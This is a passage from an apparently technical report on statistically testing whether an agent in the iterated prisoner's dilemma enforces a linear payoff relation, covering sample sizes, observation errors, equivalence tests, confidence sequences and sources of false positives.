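An investigator with only payoff totals would see scattered points and might conclude that X enforces nothing. A log of every round allows a better test. For each co-player, the investigator can divide 7 times the number of CD rounds by the sum of 8 times the number of DC rounds and 2 times the number of DD rounds. If X enforces the constraint, this ratio should approach the same ℓ against every co-player in long matches. If the investigator already has a value of ℓ in mind, the earlier two-sided test applies to the average of the new quantity.

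Dimou and McAvoy point out that all three versions lead a selfish Y to mutual cooperation. Once Y has learned to cooperate, the log contains only CC rounds, and the ratio is zero divided by zero.

### One-sided tests and extreme matches

To test a stated bound, write the discrepancy so that its average should not be negative. Over T rounds, reject the bound at the 5% level if the average is below

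−W/T − W√(ln 20 / 2T).

This is the earlier limit with 20 in place of 40, because only departures in one direction count. The investigator again has to choose the largest W to allow for.

Suppose X plays win-stay, lose-shift against a Y that always defects, and the investigator tests whether X is a rival. If p_CD can be as high as 1/2, W is 10 and the limit for 60 rounds is −1.75. X's average lead is −2.5, so the test rejects the bound.

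The term W/T prevents false alarms at the end of a match. If Y cooperates with tit-for-tat for 59 rounds and defects in the last, its average payoff is 3.03. This exceeds the partner's ceiling of 3 by 2/60, the amount the term allows.

With several co-players, the investigator should look at the worst match, because the bound is supposed to hold against each of them. If X leads by 1 point per round in 19 matches and trails by 1 in the last, the overall average is a comfortable lead of 0.9. But the worst of many matches will look bad partly by chance. Replacing 20 in the formula by 20 times the number of matches corrects for this. For a suspected rival with W = 5, the limits are:

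| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One match | −0.87 | −0.28 |
| Worst of 20 matches | −1.20 | −0.40 |

If X trails one of 20 co-players by half a point per round, 500-round matches are long enough for the test to reject the bound, but 60-round matches are too short.

### Finding the edge of the cloud

An investigator with no bound in mind can estimate one by quantile regression. Unlike ordinary regression, which fits a line through the middle of the points, quantile regression can fit one near their upper edge. For the 95% quantile, a point above the line counts 19 times as much as a point equally far below it, so the best line leaves about 5% of the points above it.

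For the equal mixture of tit-for-tat and defection, the upper edge has a slope of 1/3.5, or about 0.29, until X's average reaches 2.75, and is flat after that. A single straight line fitted to the whole range would combine the two parts and give the wrong factor.

The method needs many matches, because with only 20 the position of the 95% line depends on one or two points. Luck and payoff noise also push points outward, which makes the region look larger than it is. A bound fitted to a set of matches will agree with those matches, so the investigator should test it on different co-players.

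### What it takes to press against a bound

One clear violation refutes a bound, but even a thousand matches without a violation may not support it. For instance, if Y always cooperates, X earns at least as much as Y whatever strategy X uses, so those matches are no evidence that X is a rival.

Testing an agent against two very different co-players may still miss a violation. Suppose X opens with defection and then plays (1, 1/2, 1, 0). Both agents average 3 if Y always cooperates and 1 if Y always defects, so X appears to keep payoffs equal. If Y instead cooperates only after mutual defection, X responds to that cooperation by cooperating for two rounds on average, while Y defects. X then averages 1.5 and Y averages 2.75, so X is not a rival.

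Hilbe and colleagues prove that this co-player and one that always defects are enough to detect any memory-one strategy that is not a rival. For a suspected partner that is never the first to defect, the two co-players needed are one that always defects and one that defects only in the first round and after mutual cooperation. More generally, the payoff region of a memory-one strategy has at most 11 corners, according to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021). A few well-chosen co-players could therefore map the region's boundary better than thousands of random ones.

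A recent paper illustrates how testing against random co-players can mislead. *Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies a game in which agents incur an internal cost for acting against their private thoughts, and proposes strategies that enforce strict inequalities between payoffs. In one example, cooperating while thinking of defection costs 0.01 and defecting while thinking of cooperation costs 2. The paper claims that X keeps Y's average payoff below 1 whatever Y does, and supports this with a plot of 10,000 randomly drawn co-players.

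The claim fails against a Y that always cooperates and always thinks of cooperation. X then cooperates in 33.7% of rounds, and Y averages 1.01. Raising the larger cost would make no difference, because this Y never incurs it. Co-players very close to this one also average more than 1, but random draws are unlikely to produce them. In the example, X enforces a ceiling of 1.01. Without internal costs, the construction reduces to ordinary ZD strategies, so it adds no new bound for logs of the standard game.

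## How much data the tests need when payoffs are noisy

Randomness in a log can come from X's choices, from mistakes the agents make when they act or observe each other, and from payoff noise. A longer log averages out X's random choices and most payoff noise, but mistakes can change the relation that X enforces or leave X unable to enforce one.

Payoff noise averages out if its mean is zero and X does not react to it. X might react if it has to work out Y's move from its own payoff. Errors that are always in the same direction do not average out. In the model by Liu and colleagues, for example, the internal cost of acting against one's private thoughts can only lower a payoff, so it shifts the average however long the match lasts.

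### Mistakes in acting and observing

X's mistakes weaken enforcement, but Y's do not, because the relation holds whatever Y does. The table shows the long-run average discrepancy for strong extortion when X makes mistakes but does not adjust its strategy for them. These figures and the sample sizes in the rest of the section are original calculations.

| X's mistakes | Y always defects | Y always cooperates |
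|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the wrong move in 5% of rounds | −0.65 | 0.17 |
| Misreads Y's move in 5% of rounds | −0.35 | 0.41 |

Since the discrepancy now depends on Y, X no longer enforces the relation exactly. If X makes the wrong move in 5% of rounds and Y always defects, X averages 0.95 and Y averages 1.20, so X, the extortioner, scores less than Y.

X can sometimes compensate for its errors by adjusting what it intends to do. If it makes the wrong move with probability *e*, it can still produce any cooperation probability between *e* and 1 − *e*. X can therefore still play the equaliser (5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which holds Y's average payoff at 2, if *e* is at most 1/6. Any error rate above zero rules out exact extortion, because it requires X never to cooperate after mutual defection.

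Misreading Y has a similar effect. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, studied a game in which each agent sees only a signal of the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. An agent's payoff depends on its own move and the signal, so it cannot detect the error from its payoff. They proved that X cannot extort from the mutual-defection baseline, however rare the errors are. To do so, X would have to defect after every round of mutual defection, even when it thought Y had cooperated. It would then also have to defect after DC, and could never reward Y's cooperation.

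X can still enforce what Hao and colleagues call weak extortion, in which the line crosses the diagonal above the mutual-defection payoff. X's payoff rises faster than Y's along this line, but Y earns more than X below the crossing point.

*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) derives formulas for the remaining possibilities. The table shows their results for very long matches, with expected payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 for the four pairs of moves.

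| Share of rounds in which X misreads Y | Payoffs at which an equaliser can hold Y | Smallest factor χ on a rising line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.06 to 2.89 | 1.30 |
| 10% | 1.13 to 2.75 | 1.77 |
| 20% | 1.33 to 2.33 | 4.33 |
| 30% | None | None |

Both kinds of strategy become impossible at an error rate of 2/7, or about 29%. A factor of 3 is possible only at error rates up to 1/6. An investigator who knows how often X misreads Y can therefore rule out some relations before looking at the log. Even fewer relations are possible when matches end at random. Without errors, an equaliser needs matches that average at least 2 rounds, and if X misreads Y 20% of the time, the minimum average rises to 4.3 rounds.

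Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, showed that ZD and unconditional strategies are still the only memory-one strategies that enforce a line when moves are sometimes misread. Under these errors, tit-for-tat enforces a line only for special payoffs, and the line changes. In their example, with payoffs of 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0 for CC, CD, DC and DD, misreading 10% of Y's moves lowers the slope from 1 to 0.575. X's payoff then varies 1.74 times as much as Y's, so an agent that is only trying to reciprocate produces a line that resembles weak extortion. With the payoffs used in this report, tit-for-tat enforces no line under these errors.

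### Rounds needed to detect a departure

Suppose X makes no mistakes and the investigator tests for an extortion factor of 3. Let V be the variance that each round contributes to the total discrepancy in a long match. The average discrepancy over T rounds then has a standard error of √(V/T).

X's luck contributes 38.2 to V if X plays strong extortion and Y always cooperates. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each recorded payoff. If the errors are independent, they add σ² + 9σ², so

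V = 38.2 + 10σ².

At the 5% level, the test rejects the relation if the average discrepancy is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a true discrepancy of δ in 80% of logs, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

T = 7.85V/δ².

| True average discrepancy | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
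| 0.25 | 4,800 | 6,050 | 9,800 | 16,100 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,450 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 380 | 610 | 1,000 |

X would produce an average of −0.5 against a full cooperator if its true factor were about 2.5, and an average of 0.5 if the factor were about 3.6.

How much payoff noise adds to V depends on the relation being tested. A test for an equaliser needs only Y's payoff, so noise adds σ². In a test for extortion with factor χ, noise adds (1 + χ²)σ², or 101σ² when χ = 10.

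The formula ignores the ends of the match, which can shift the average by only 0.01 in 1,200 rounds. It also assumes that V stays the same when the relation is false, which is riskier. For example, Extort-2 enforces a factor of 2. When it is tested for a factor of 3 against a full cooperator, its average discrepancy is −1.25. By the formula, 190 rounds would be enough to detect this, but an investigator who estimated V from the log would need about 400, because Extort-2's discrepancies come in longer runs, which raise V to 79. It is safer to estimate V from a pilot log and plan for a larger value.

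Without payoff noise, the investigator would need about 2,100 rounds to detect a discrepancy of 0.5 with 80% power using the Azuma–Hoeffding limit, compared with about 1,200 using the normal approximation.

### Equivalence tests

A log may pass the test because X enforces the relation, or because the log is too short or noisy to rule the relation out. In a 60-round match against a full cooperator, Extort-2 would wrongly pass a test for a factor of 3 about 60% of the time. If the payoffs also had noise with σ = 3, it would pass more than 80% of the time. Because a false relation is more likely to pass when the log is short or noisy, a pass alone is not good evidence that X enforces the relation.

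An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first chooses a margin, the largest average discrepancy that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true discrepancy lies outside this margin, and the data must reject it on both sides. In practice:

1. Choose the margin *m* before looking at the log.
2. Calculate the average discrepancy and its standard error.
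3. Accept the relation, to within *m*, if the average plus or minus 1.645 standard errors lies entirely between −*m* and *m*.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. If the true discrepancy is exactly zero, an 80% chance of passing requires a margin of 2.93 standard errors, so

T = 8.57V/m².

For strong extortion against a full cooperator, showing that the discrepancy lies within ±0.5 takes about 1,300 rounds without payoff noise and about 2,700 with σ = 2. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers. The test also needs more rounds if the true discrepancy is small but not zero. If it is 0.25, for example, showing that it lies within ±0.5 takes about 3,800 rounds without noise.

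The ordinary test can reject an exact factor even when the equivalence test places the discrepancy within the chosen margin, because a departure can be real but too small to matter. For the strong extortion program in Hangzhou, the average discrepancy was −0.166, and the ordinary test rejects an exact factor of 3. The interval for the equivalence test runs from −0.23 to −0.10, which lies within margins of both 0.5 and 0.25.

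An equivalence test is also more useful if X makes mistakes. An extortioner that misreads 5% of Y's moves does not enforce the exact relation, so a test of that relation will reject it given a long enough log. The investigator may still want to know whether the departure from the relation stays within 0.5 against every co-player.

Investigators should justify the margin, for example as the smallest payoff difference that would change how Y ought to respond. If they choose it after seeing the interval, they can make almost any relation pass the test. Even with a well-chosen margin, the conclusion applies only to the co-players in the log.

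### Rounds needed to estimate the contrast

The contrast is the weighted sum of X's four cooperation probabilities that equals zero for every ZD strategy. If the four outcomes are equally common in N rounds, each probability has N/4 responses behind it. A probability near 1/2 has a variance of 0.25 divided by that number, and the squared weights add up to 18. The variance of the contrast is therefore

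18 × 0.25/(N/4) = 18/N.

Estimating the contrast to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 6,900 rounds, found by solving 1.96√(18/N) = 0.1 for N. Distinguishing a ZD strategy from an unconditional one takes far fewer, because unconditional strategies have a contrast of −1. Under the same assumptions, about 140 rounds would give 80% power.

The tests need many more rounds when some outcomes are rare. If 97% of rounds are CC and each of the other outcomes makes up 1%, the same precision takes about 87,000 rounds, with the probabilities still near 1/2. The tournament validation in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* had 120,000 rounds for each pairing, so its accurate results are little evidence of how accurate the tests would be on logs of ordinary length.

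Payoff noise does not affect the contrast if the log records the moves. If it doesn't, the investigator has to infer each outcome from the payoffs, for instance by choosing the closest of the four possible payoff pairs. With independent normal noise, about 0.2% of DD rounds would have payoffs closer to CC's than to DD's at σ = 0.5, and about 8% would at σ = 1.

Errors in the recorded moves bias the estimates, and a longer log does not remove the bias. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat perfectly, the four outcomes are equally common, and the log reverses Y's move in 5% of rounds. The estimated probabilities approach (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05), and the contrast approaches −0.1 instead of 0. The estimates would be the same if the log were accurate and X misread 5% of Y's moves, so the investigator needs to check the recording separately before attributing the errors to X.

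### Serial correlation

If discrepancies come in runs, as they do under strong extortion, the investigator has to base the standard error on the long-run variance, V. *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* (Kutta and Shao, 2026) gives the standard formula for V, which is the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later ones. For strong extortion against a full cooperator, the variance of one round's discrepancy is 28. The correlation between discrepancies is 2/13 for neighbouring rounds, (2/13)² for rounds two apart, and so on. Twice the sum of these correlations is 4/11, so V = 28 × 15/11, or about 38.2.

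The effective sample size is the number of independent rounds that would give the same precision. The table compares three strategies that have the same average payoffs against a full cooperator.

| X's strategy | Long-run variance V | Effective size of 1,000 rounds | Rounds needed to detect 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates at random, 7 rounds in 11 | 28 | 1,000 | 880 |
| Strong extortion | 38.2 | 730 | 1,200 |
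| Press and Dyson's, with half-size corrections | 104.4 | 270 | 3,300 |

Serial correlation can also make the average more precise. If an enforcer keeps a running total of the discrepancies and corrects it every round, the discrepancies cancel almost completely, so their long-run variance is zero.

An investigator who does not know X's strategy can estimate V by dividing the log into blocks and averaging the discrepancy in each. V is approximately the variance of these averages times the number of rounds per block. The blocks must be much longer than the typical run, and there must be enough of them to estimate a variance.

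Self-normalisation avoids estimating V. The investigator measures how far the running average strayed from its final value during the log, giving later values more weight, and divides the final average by this measure. Strong serial correlation increases both numbers in the same proportion, so V cancels out. In large samples the ratio has a known but non-normal distribution, and a computer can simulate the critical values for the test. The method assumes that the series' statistical behaviour stays constant, which may not hold if Y is learning.

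### More rounds or more co-players

If X enforces the relation exactly, only the total number of rounds affects the precision of the average discrepancy. Twenty matches of 60 rounds give the same standard error as one match of 1,200 rounds, which is about 0.18 without payoff noise.

Matches must be long enough that what happens at their start and end has little effect on the average discrepancy. Strong extortion's opening advantage, about 8.3 points against a full cooperator, recurs in every match. It adds only 0.007 to the average discrepancy in a single match of 1,200 rounds, but 0.83 in 120 matches of 10 rounds. With matches that short, the investigator would almost certainly reject a program that was working as designed, and adding more matches of the same length would make that error even more likely.

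Using more co-players helps if X might not enforce the relation, because the discrepancy may then depend on Y. Suppose X's long-run discrepancy averages zero across co-players but varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall average would not reveal this variation, but the chi-squared test of the scatter between matches could. The table shows the chance of rejecting enforcement with a budget of 10,000 rounds, assuming that the investigator draws co-players at random from the population of interest, that the differences between them follow a normal distribution, that X's luck contributes 38.2 per round in every match, and that end effects are negligible.

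| Co-players × rounds each | σ = 0 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5,000 | 92% | 84% |
| 20 × 500 | Over 99% | 91% |
| 167 × 60 | 92% | 50% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 42% | 18% |

If there are only two co-players, both may happen to have discrepancies near zero, but with a thousand, each match is so short that chance obscures the differences between co-players. Matches should be longer when payoffs are noisier, because each match then needs more rounds before its average becomes informative.

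### Checking a log while it grows

All the sample sizes so far assume that the investigator chooses the number of rounds in advance and tests once. Testing repeatedly as the log grows, and stopping as soon as a result is significant, makes a false rejection more likely. Ten tests at equal intervals, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of at least one false rejection to about 19%. An investigator who never stopped testing would eventually reject a true relation.

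A confidence sequence solves this problem. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The investigator can therefore check the results after every round and stop at any point.

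For the test of a ZD strategy, Ueda's result bounds the expected total discrepancy at every length, so only X's luck needs a new limit. A standard tool for this is the Gaussian mixture bound, which goes back to the statistician Herbert Robbins. Applied here, it allows the investigator to reject enforcement as soon as the average discrepancy is further from zero than

(W/T) × [1 + √((T/4 + 16) ln((T/4 + 16)/0.04))].

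The number 16 makes the limit tight near 500 rounds, and the investigator must choose it before looking at the data. For W = 13 and no payoff noise, the limits are:

| Rounds | One test, planned in advance | A test after every round |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,200 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Continuous checking therefore requires little extra data in long matches. The limit also holds if Y decides when to end the match, even if Y waits until the total looks suspicious. If the payoffs contain independent normal noise and the relation is extortion with a factor of 3, both occurrences of T/4 become T(1/4 + 10σ²/W²).

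This limit takes enforcement as its null hypothesis, so it can only provide evidence against a relation. To show that the discrepancy lies within a margin, the investigator needs a confidence sequence for the average that doesn't assume X enforces anything. Kutta and Shao construct one by extending self-normalisation to a growing series. The sequence begins after an initial stretch of data, and its coverage approaches 95% as that stretch gets longer. The investigator could first show that the discrepancy lies within ±1, then decide to collect more data and try for ±0.5, without invalidating either conclusion.

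Their method still assumes that the series' behaviour does not change over time. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (Ge and Liu, 2026) allows the variance and correlations to change, which suits matches in which Y changes tactics. But the investigator has to estimate the long-run variance, and the average must not drift or jump for a lasting part of the series. If X is an enforcer, the second condition holds, because the expected average discrepancy settles at zero whatever Y does. If X enforces nothing and Y gradually learns to cooperate, the discrepancy may drift throughout the match, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

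When a log grows by whole matches, the co-player is the natural unit of analysis, because rounds with the same co-player tend to be similar. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) provides confidence sequences for data that arrive in such clusters. An investigator could use them to update the estimate after each new co-player and stop once it is precise enough, but the guarantee is again approximate and depends on having many clusters.

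## False positives from cooperation and other causes

A longer log reduces the effect of chance, but it does not help when two explanations predict the same payoffs. Enforcement often shares its predictions with another explanation, most commonly that both agents cooperate.

### When every pair cooperates

If X and all its co-players cooperate in every round, every match ends at (3, 3). All generous lines pass through that point, as do the line of equal payoffs and the horizontal line of an equaliser with target 3. Each of the strategies below would produce this log if X opened with cooperation. The last column shows what would happen if Y always defected instead.

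| X's strategy | Relation enforced | Averages of X and Y if Y always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | A falling line | 0 and 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Equal payoffs | 1 and 1 |
| (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | Generous, factor 3 | 0.69 and 2.23 |
| (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3) | Equaliser, target 3 | 0.5 and 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | None | 0.5 and 3 |

Cooperative agents may have no reason to supply the missing information. For instance, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* points out that if both agents use partner strategies, neither gains by changing strategy.

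Payoff noise can hide the problem by spreading the points into a cloud. If each recorded payoff contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the averages over 200-round matches have a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07, whichever strategy X uses. A regression through this cloud has an expected slope of zero. The slope would usually fall within 0.5 of zero with 20 co-players and within 0.06 with 1,000, so the larger study would seem to show very precisely that X is an equaliser with target 3. Longer matches would shrink the cloud without changing its shape.

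Correcting for noise does not fix the slope estimate. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of X's averages leaves about zero, and the covariance is also about zero, so the corrected slope is roughly zero divided by zero. Deming regression returns a slope, but the direction of the line is random.

An equivalence test doesn't prevent these false positives either. With twenty matches of 200 rounds, it would almost always find that the average discrepancy is within 0.25 of zero for equal payoffs, for generosity with a factor of 3, and for an equaliser with a target of 3. All three conclusions are correct, but only for these co-players.

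Uninterrupted cooperation is evidence against extortion. For an extortion factor of 3, the discrepancy is −4 in every CC round, which is outside the limit for a 60-round match.

Before fitting a line, an investigator should therefore check that the co-players' averages vary by clearly more than noise would explain. If they don't, a few accidental defections may still be informative. If Y defects by mistake twice in each of the 20 matches, the log contains about 40 responses to CD, enough to estimate X's probability of cooperating after CD to within about 0.15. That would easily distinguish an agent that always cooperates from the equaliser in the table, which cooperates a third of the time after CD. Without such mistakes, the investigator needs to vary the co-players deliberately.

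### Equal payoffs

Equal averages can mean that X enforces equality. Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy that does this, but Mamiya and Ichinose show that every strategy of the form (1, *p*, 1 − *p*, 0) with *p* < 1 does too. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0) corrects inequality half as fast as tit-for-tat.

Equal payoffs can also come from symmetry. If both agents run the same program and start in the same way, their expected payoffs are equal whatever the program does. This is true even if both choose their moves by coin toss in every round and so never react to each other.

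If the agents do not cooperate in every round, the gap between their totals can distinguish the two explanations. Under tit-for-tat, the gap never exceeds 5 points. If both agents choose by coin toss, the gap changes by 5 points in half of all rounds, in either direction, so after 200 rounds it has a standard deviation of 50 points. The gap between their averages would then typically be about 0.25, which might look like ordinary scatter around the line but is ten times the largest gap possible under tit-for-tat.

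A report of enforcement should state which payoff relation X enforces and who benefits from it, because X can enforce equal payoffs without exploiting the other agent.

### Unequal payoffs without enforcement

Unequal payoffs can persist in match after match without either agent enforcing a payoff relationship, because the agents may be in an equilibrium of the repeated game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing strategy alone. The folk theorem describes the average payoffs that agents can reach in equilibrium when future rounds matter enough to them. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) applies it to the prisoner's dilemma. Any possible pair of average payoffs in which each agent gets more than the mutual-defection payoff can occur in equilibrium, because each agent can threaten to defect if the other departs from the agreed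 pattern.

In the present game, the threat of permanent defection can sustain payoffs on an extortion line. Suppose two agents settle into an 11-round cycle in which Y always cooperates and X cooperates seven times and defects four times, and both will defect forever if either departs from it. X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91, the same payoffs that strong extortion produces against a full cooperator. If X's defections are spread out evenly, neither agent gains by departing from the cycle as long as matches average about five rounds or more.

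The log would be the same if X were using the feedback strategy that enforces a factor of 3 by keeping a running total. The logs would differ only if Y departed from the cycle. If Y defected once and then went back to cooperating, the feedback strategy would restore the 3-to-1 ratio of gains. Under the agreement, X would keep defecting, and the averages would approach 5 for X and 0 for Y, far from the extortion line.

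Agents can reach such outcomes without any agreement. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied two agents that learn in the same way. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after the other cooperates and another after the other defects, and it gradually adjusts both to raise its own payoff. With the payoffs used here, the agents may end up both cooperating, both defecting, or in a stable state where one earns more than the other. Slight differences in their initial strategies can determine which state they reach and which agent earns more.

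Their equations allow, for example, a stable state in which X cooperates with probability 0.45 after Y cooperates and 0.07 after Y defects, while Y cooperates with probability 0.90 after X cooperates and 0.47 after X defects. The first row of the table gives the averages in that state. In the other rows, X's strategy stays the same and Y's changes.

| What Y does | π_X | π_Y | X's gain divided by Y's |
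|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the strategy it learned | 2.92 | 1.42 | 4.6 |
| Always cooperates | 4.09 | 1.36 | 8.6 |
| Always defects | 0.93 | 1.28 | X has no gain |

X exploits Y in the first row but does not enforce the ratio of 4.6. For an agent that responds only to Y's last move, the contrast that tests for a ZD strategy is the difference between the agent's two probabilities, minus 1. With these payoffs, the contrast is zero only for tit-for-tat, and here it is −0.62. Fujimoto and Kaneko distinguish this exploitation from Press and Dyson's because it results from both agents trying to do well for themselves. Y punishes X too weakly to prevent the inequality, but would earn less by always cooperating or always defecting.

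The payoffs need not even come from an equilibrium. Economists have debated whether they do in the case of pricing algorithms, which often learn to charge more than the competitive price. In an influential study, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two such algorithms to cut its price for one period. The other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a reward-and-punishment scheme.

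Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market and stopped the learning before testing them. They reproduced the pattern, but forcing a price *increase* usually provoked the same response. In 914 of the pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so the return carried no information about what had disturbed them. The short price cut did not raise profit in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation, which the researchers calculated exactly for each algorithm, would have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. High prices survived because neither algorithm had found that deviation, and an investigator who tested only one kind of deviation would have mistaken this for deterrence.

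Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish, but they can still arrive at high prices, which economists call spurious collusion, according to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026).

### Agents that ignore each other

An unconditional strategy enforces a linear payoff relationship, so detecting that relationship is a false positive only if the claim is that X responds to Y or extorts Y.

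Ichinose and Masuda proved that ZD and unconditional strategies are the only memory-one strategies that enforce a line in this game. A line that holds against every Y must hold against one that always cooperates and one that always defects. These conditions leave two possibilities. The first is the family of ZD strategies. The second fixes the position of the line but not all of X's probabilities. In that case, requiring the line to hold against two more co-players, one that cooperates only after mutual cooperation and one that cooperates only after mutual defection, forces X's probabilities to be equal, which makes X's strategy unconditional.

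Their formulas also give the position of the line. If X cooperates with probability *q* in every round, the present payoffs give

baseline = 1 + 3q − q²

slope = −(1 + q)/(4 − q).

The slope runs from −1/4 if X always defects to −2/3 if X always cooperates, so a clearly rising line cannot come from an unconditional X in this game. But a slope in that range does not prove that X is unconditional, because Hilbe and colleagues show that a ZD strategy can also enforce each of these lines. For example, (0.4, 0, 0.6, 1) enforces the same line as tossing a coin.

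With a log of every round, the investigator can usually tell these two apart with a chi-squared test of whether X's four cooperation rates differ. The statistic has three degrees of freedom, and its 5% critical value is 7.8. If X plays strong extortion and Y tosses a coin, roughly 30 rounds give an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that X is unconditional.

A difference between the rates may mean only that X tends to repeat its own moves. To find out whether X responds to Y, the investigator should compare outcomes in which X made the same move (CC with CD, and DC with DD).

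These slopes are specific to the prisoner's dilemma. In the snowdrift game, two people are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other clear it, but clearing it alone is better than staying stuck. Suppose each gets 3 if both work and 0 if neither does, while a lone worker gets 2 and the idler gets 4. If X never works, X gets 4 and Y gets 2 when Y works, and both get 0 when Y doesn't, so X's average is always exactly twice Y's. X therefore enforces an extortionate line with a factor of 2 while ignoring Y's moves.

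Errors can also change the slope. In the game that Mamiya and Ichinose use as an example, an agent that always defects enforces a line with a slope of −1/3. If each agent misreads the other's move in 30% of rounds, and its payoff depends on the move it perceives, the slope becomes −5/6.

### Payoffs that are already on a line

In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs add up to the same number in every round, so every match falls exactly on a line with a slope of −1, whatever either agent does. A regression would fit perfectly, but because of the game's rules rather than enforcement by either agent.

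Rock-paper-scissors is an example if a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (Ueda and Tanaka, 2018) proved that it has no ZD strategies. To hold its own average payoff at zero with a ZD strategy, X would need one action that never loses and another that never wins, and rock-paper-scissors has neither. X can hold its expected payoff at zero by choosing each action with probability 1/3, but that strategy is unconditional.

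When both agents receive the same reward, as members of a team might, their payoffs are always equal and fit the diagonal perfectly.

To avoid both mistakes, the investigator should calculate the discrepancy for every possible outcome before looking at the log. If it is always zero, the relation holds automatically, so there is nothing to test.

The same problem can arise in the prisoner's dilemma when only two of the four outcomes occur, because two payoff pairs always lie on a line. If the agents take turns defecting, every round is CD or DC and the payoffs always add up to 5. If they are copies of one program with the same random seed, they may always make the same move, so every round is CC or DD and the payoffs are always equal. The log should therefore include all four outcomes, or at least three that do not all lie on the line under test.

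### Shared shocks

Outside the laboratory, payoffs may also depend on conditions that neither agent controls. For example, both agents may do well on an easy task and badly on a hard one. A plot of one agent's payoff against the other's over many matches would then slope upward even if neither agent reacted to the other.

Suppose that if every task were equally hard, the two agents' average payoffs would vary independently from match to match, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that differences in difficulty add a shared shift with a standard deviation of 0.6. The expected slope is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04), or 0.9, which is close to the slope of 1 that equal payoffs would give. If difficulty moves Y's payoff only a third as much as X's, the expected slope falls to (0.6 × 0.2)/(0.36 + 0.04), or 0.3, which is about what extortion or generosity with a factor of 3.3 would give.

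To correct for this, the investigator can have several pairs work on each task and subtract the task's average payoff from each agent's result. The expected slope would then be zero in both examples. If each task appears only once, the investigator needs a separate measure of difficulty, such as how well other agents do on similar tasks.

A log of moves is safer, because a shock to the payoffs does not change the counts of what X did. But the counts can still mislead if the agents respond to difficulty. Suppose tasks are easy or hard, and each round's task has a 90% chance of being as hard as the last. Both agents cooperate with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones, and neither pays any attention to the other. The counts would approach these rates:

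| Previous outcome | How often X cooperates next | How often X cooperates next if the new task is easy |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| CD | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DC | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| DD | 0.19 | 0.9 |

In the middle column, X's cooperation depends on how hard the task is, which Y's previous move helps predict. X therefore cooperates more often after CC than after CD, and more often after DC than after DD, as if it were rewarding Y's cooperation. Splitting the counts by difficulty removes these differences.

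### Pooled scenarios

Combining matches from different scenarios to get a larger sample can create a slope that exists in none of them. Suppose X tosses a coin in every round and plays half its matches for double stakes. Its co-players' cooperation rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At each stakes level, the points lie on a line with a slope of −0.43. But both agents average 2.25 at normal stakes and 4.5 at double stakes, so the double-stakes group is above and to the right of the other. A single regression through both groups has an expected slope of 0.30, close to the 1/3 that an extortion factor of 3 would give.

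Pooling scenarios can also hide enforcement. Suppose X plays strong extortion in two scenarios, and its average payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each. In the second scenario, X pays Y a fixed fee of 1 point per round. The line relating Y's average payoff to X's has a slope of 1/3 in both scenarios, but the fee lowers X's averages and raises Y's in the second, so the pooled slope is −0.21.

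In both cases, the investigator can subtract each scenario's average from the payoffs before fitting the line, which recovers the slopes of −0.43 and 1/3. This assumes the slope is the same in every scenario. X might enforce different relations in different scenarios, so the investigator should also fit a separate line to each scenario and compare the lines. Subtracting the averages also removes the intercept, so only the separate fits can distinguish extortion from generosity.

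### Which agent is responsible

After ruling out these explanations, the investigator still has to work out which agent enforces the relation. If X plays the same strategy against widely varying co-players and the points still fall on one line, that is evidence that X enforces the relation.

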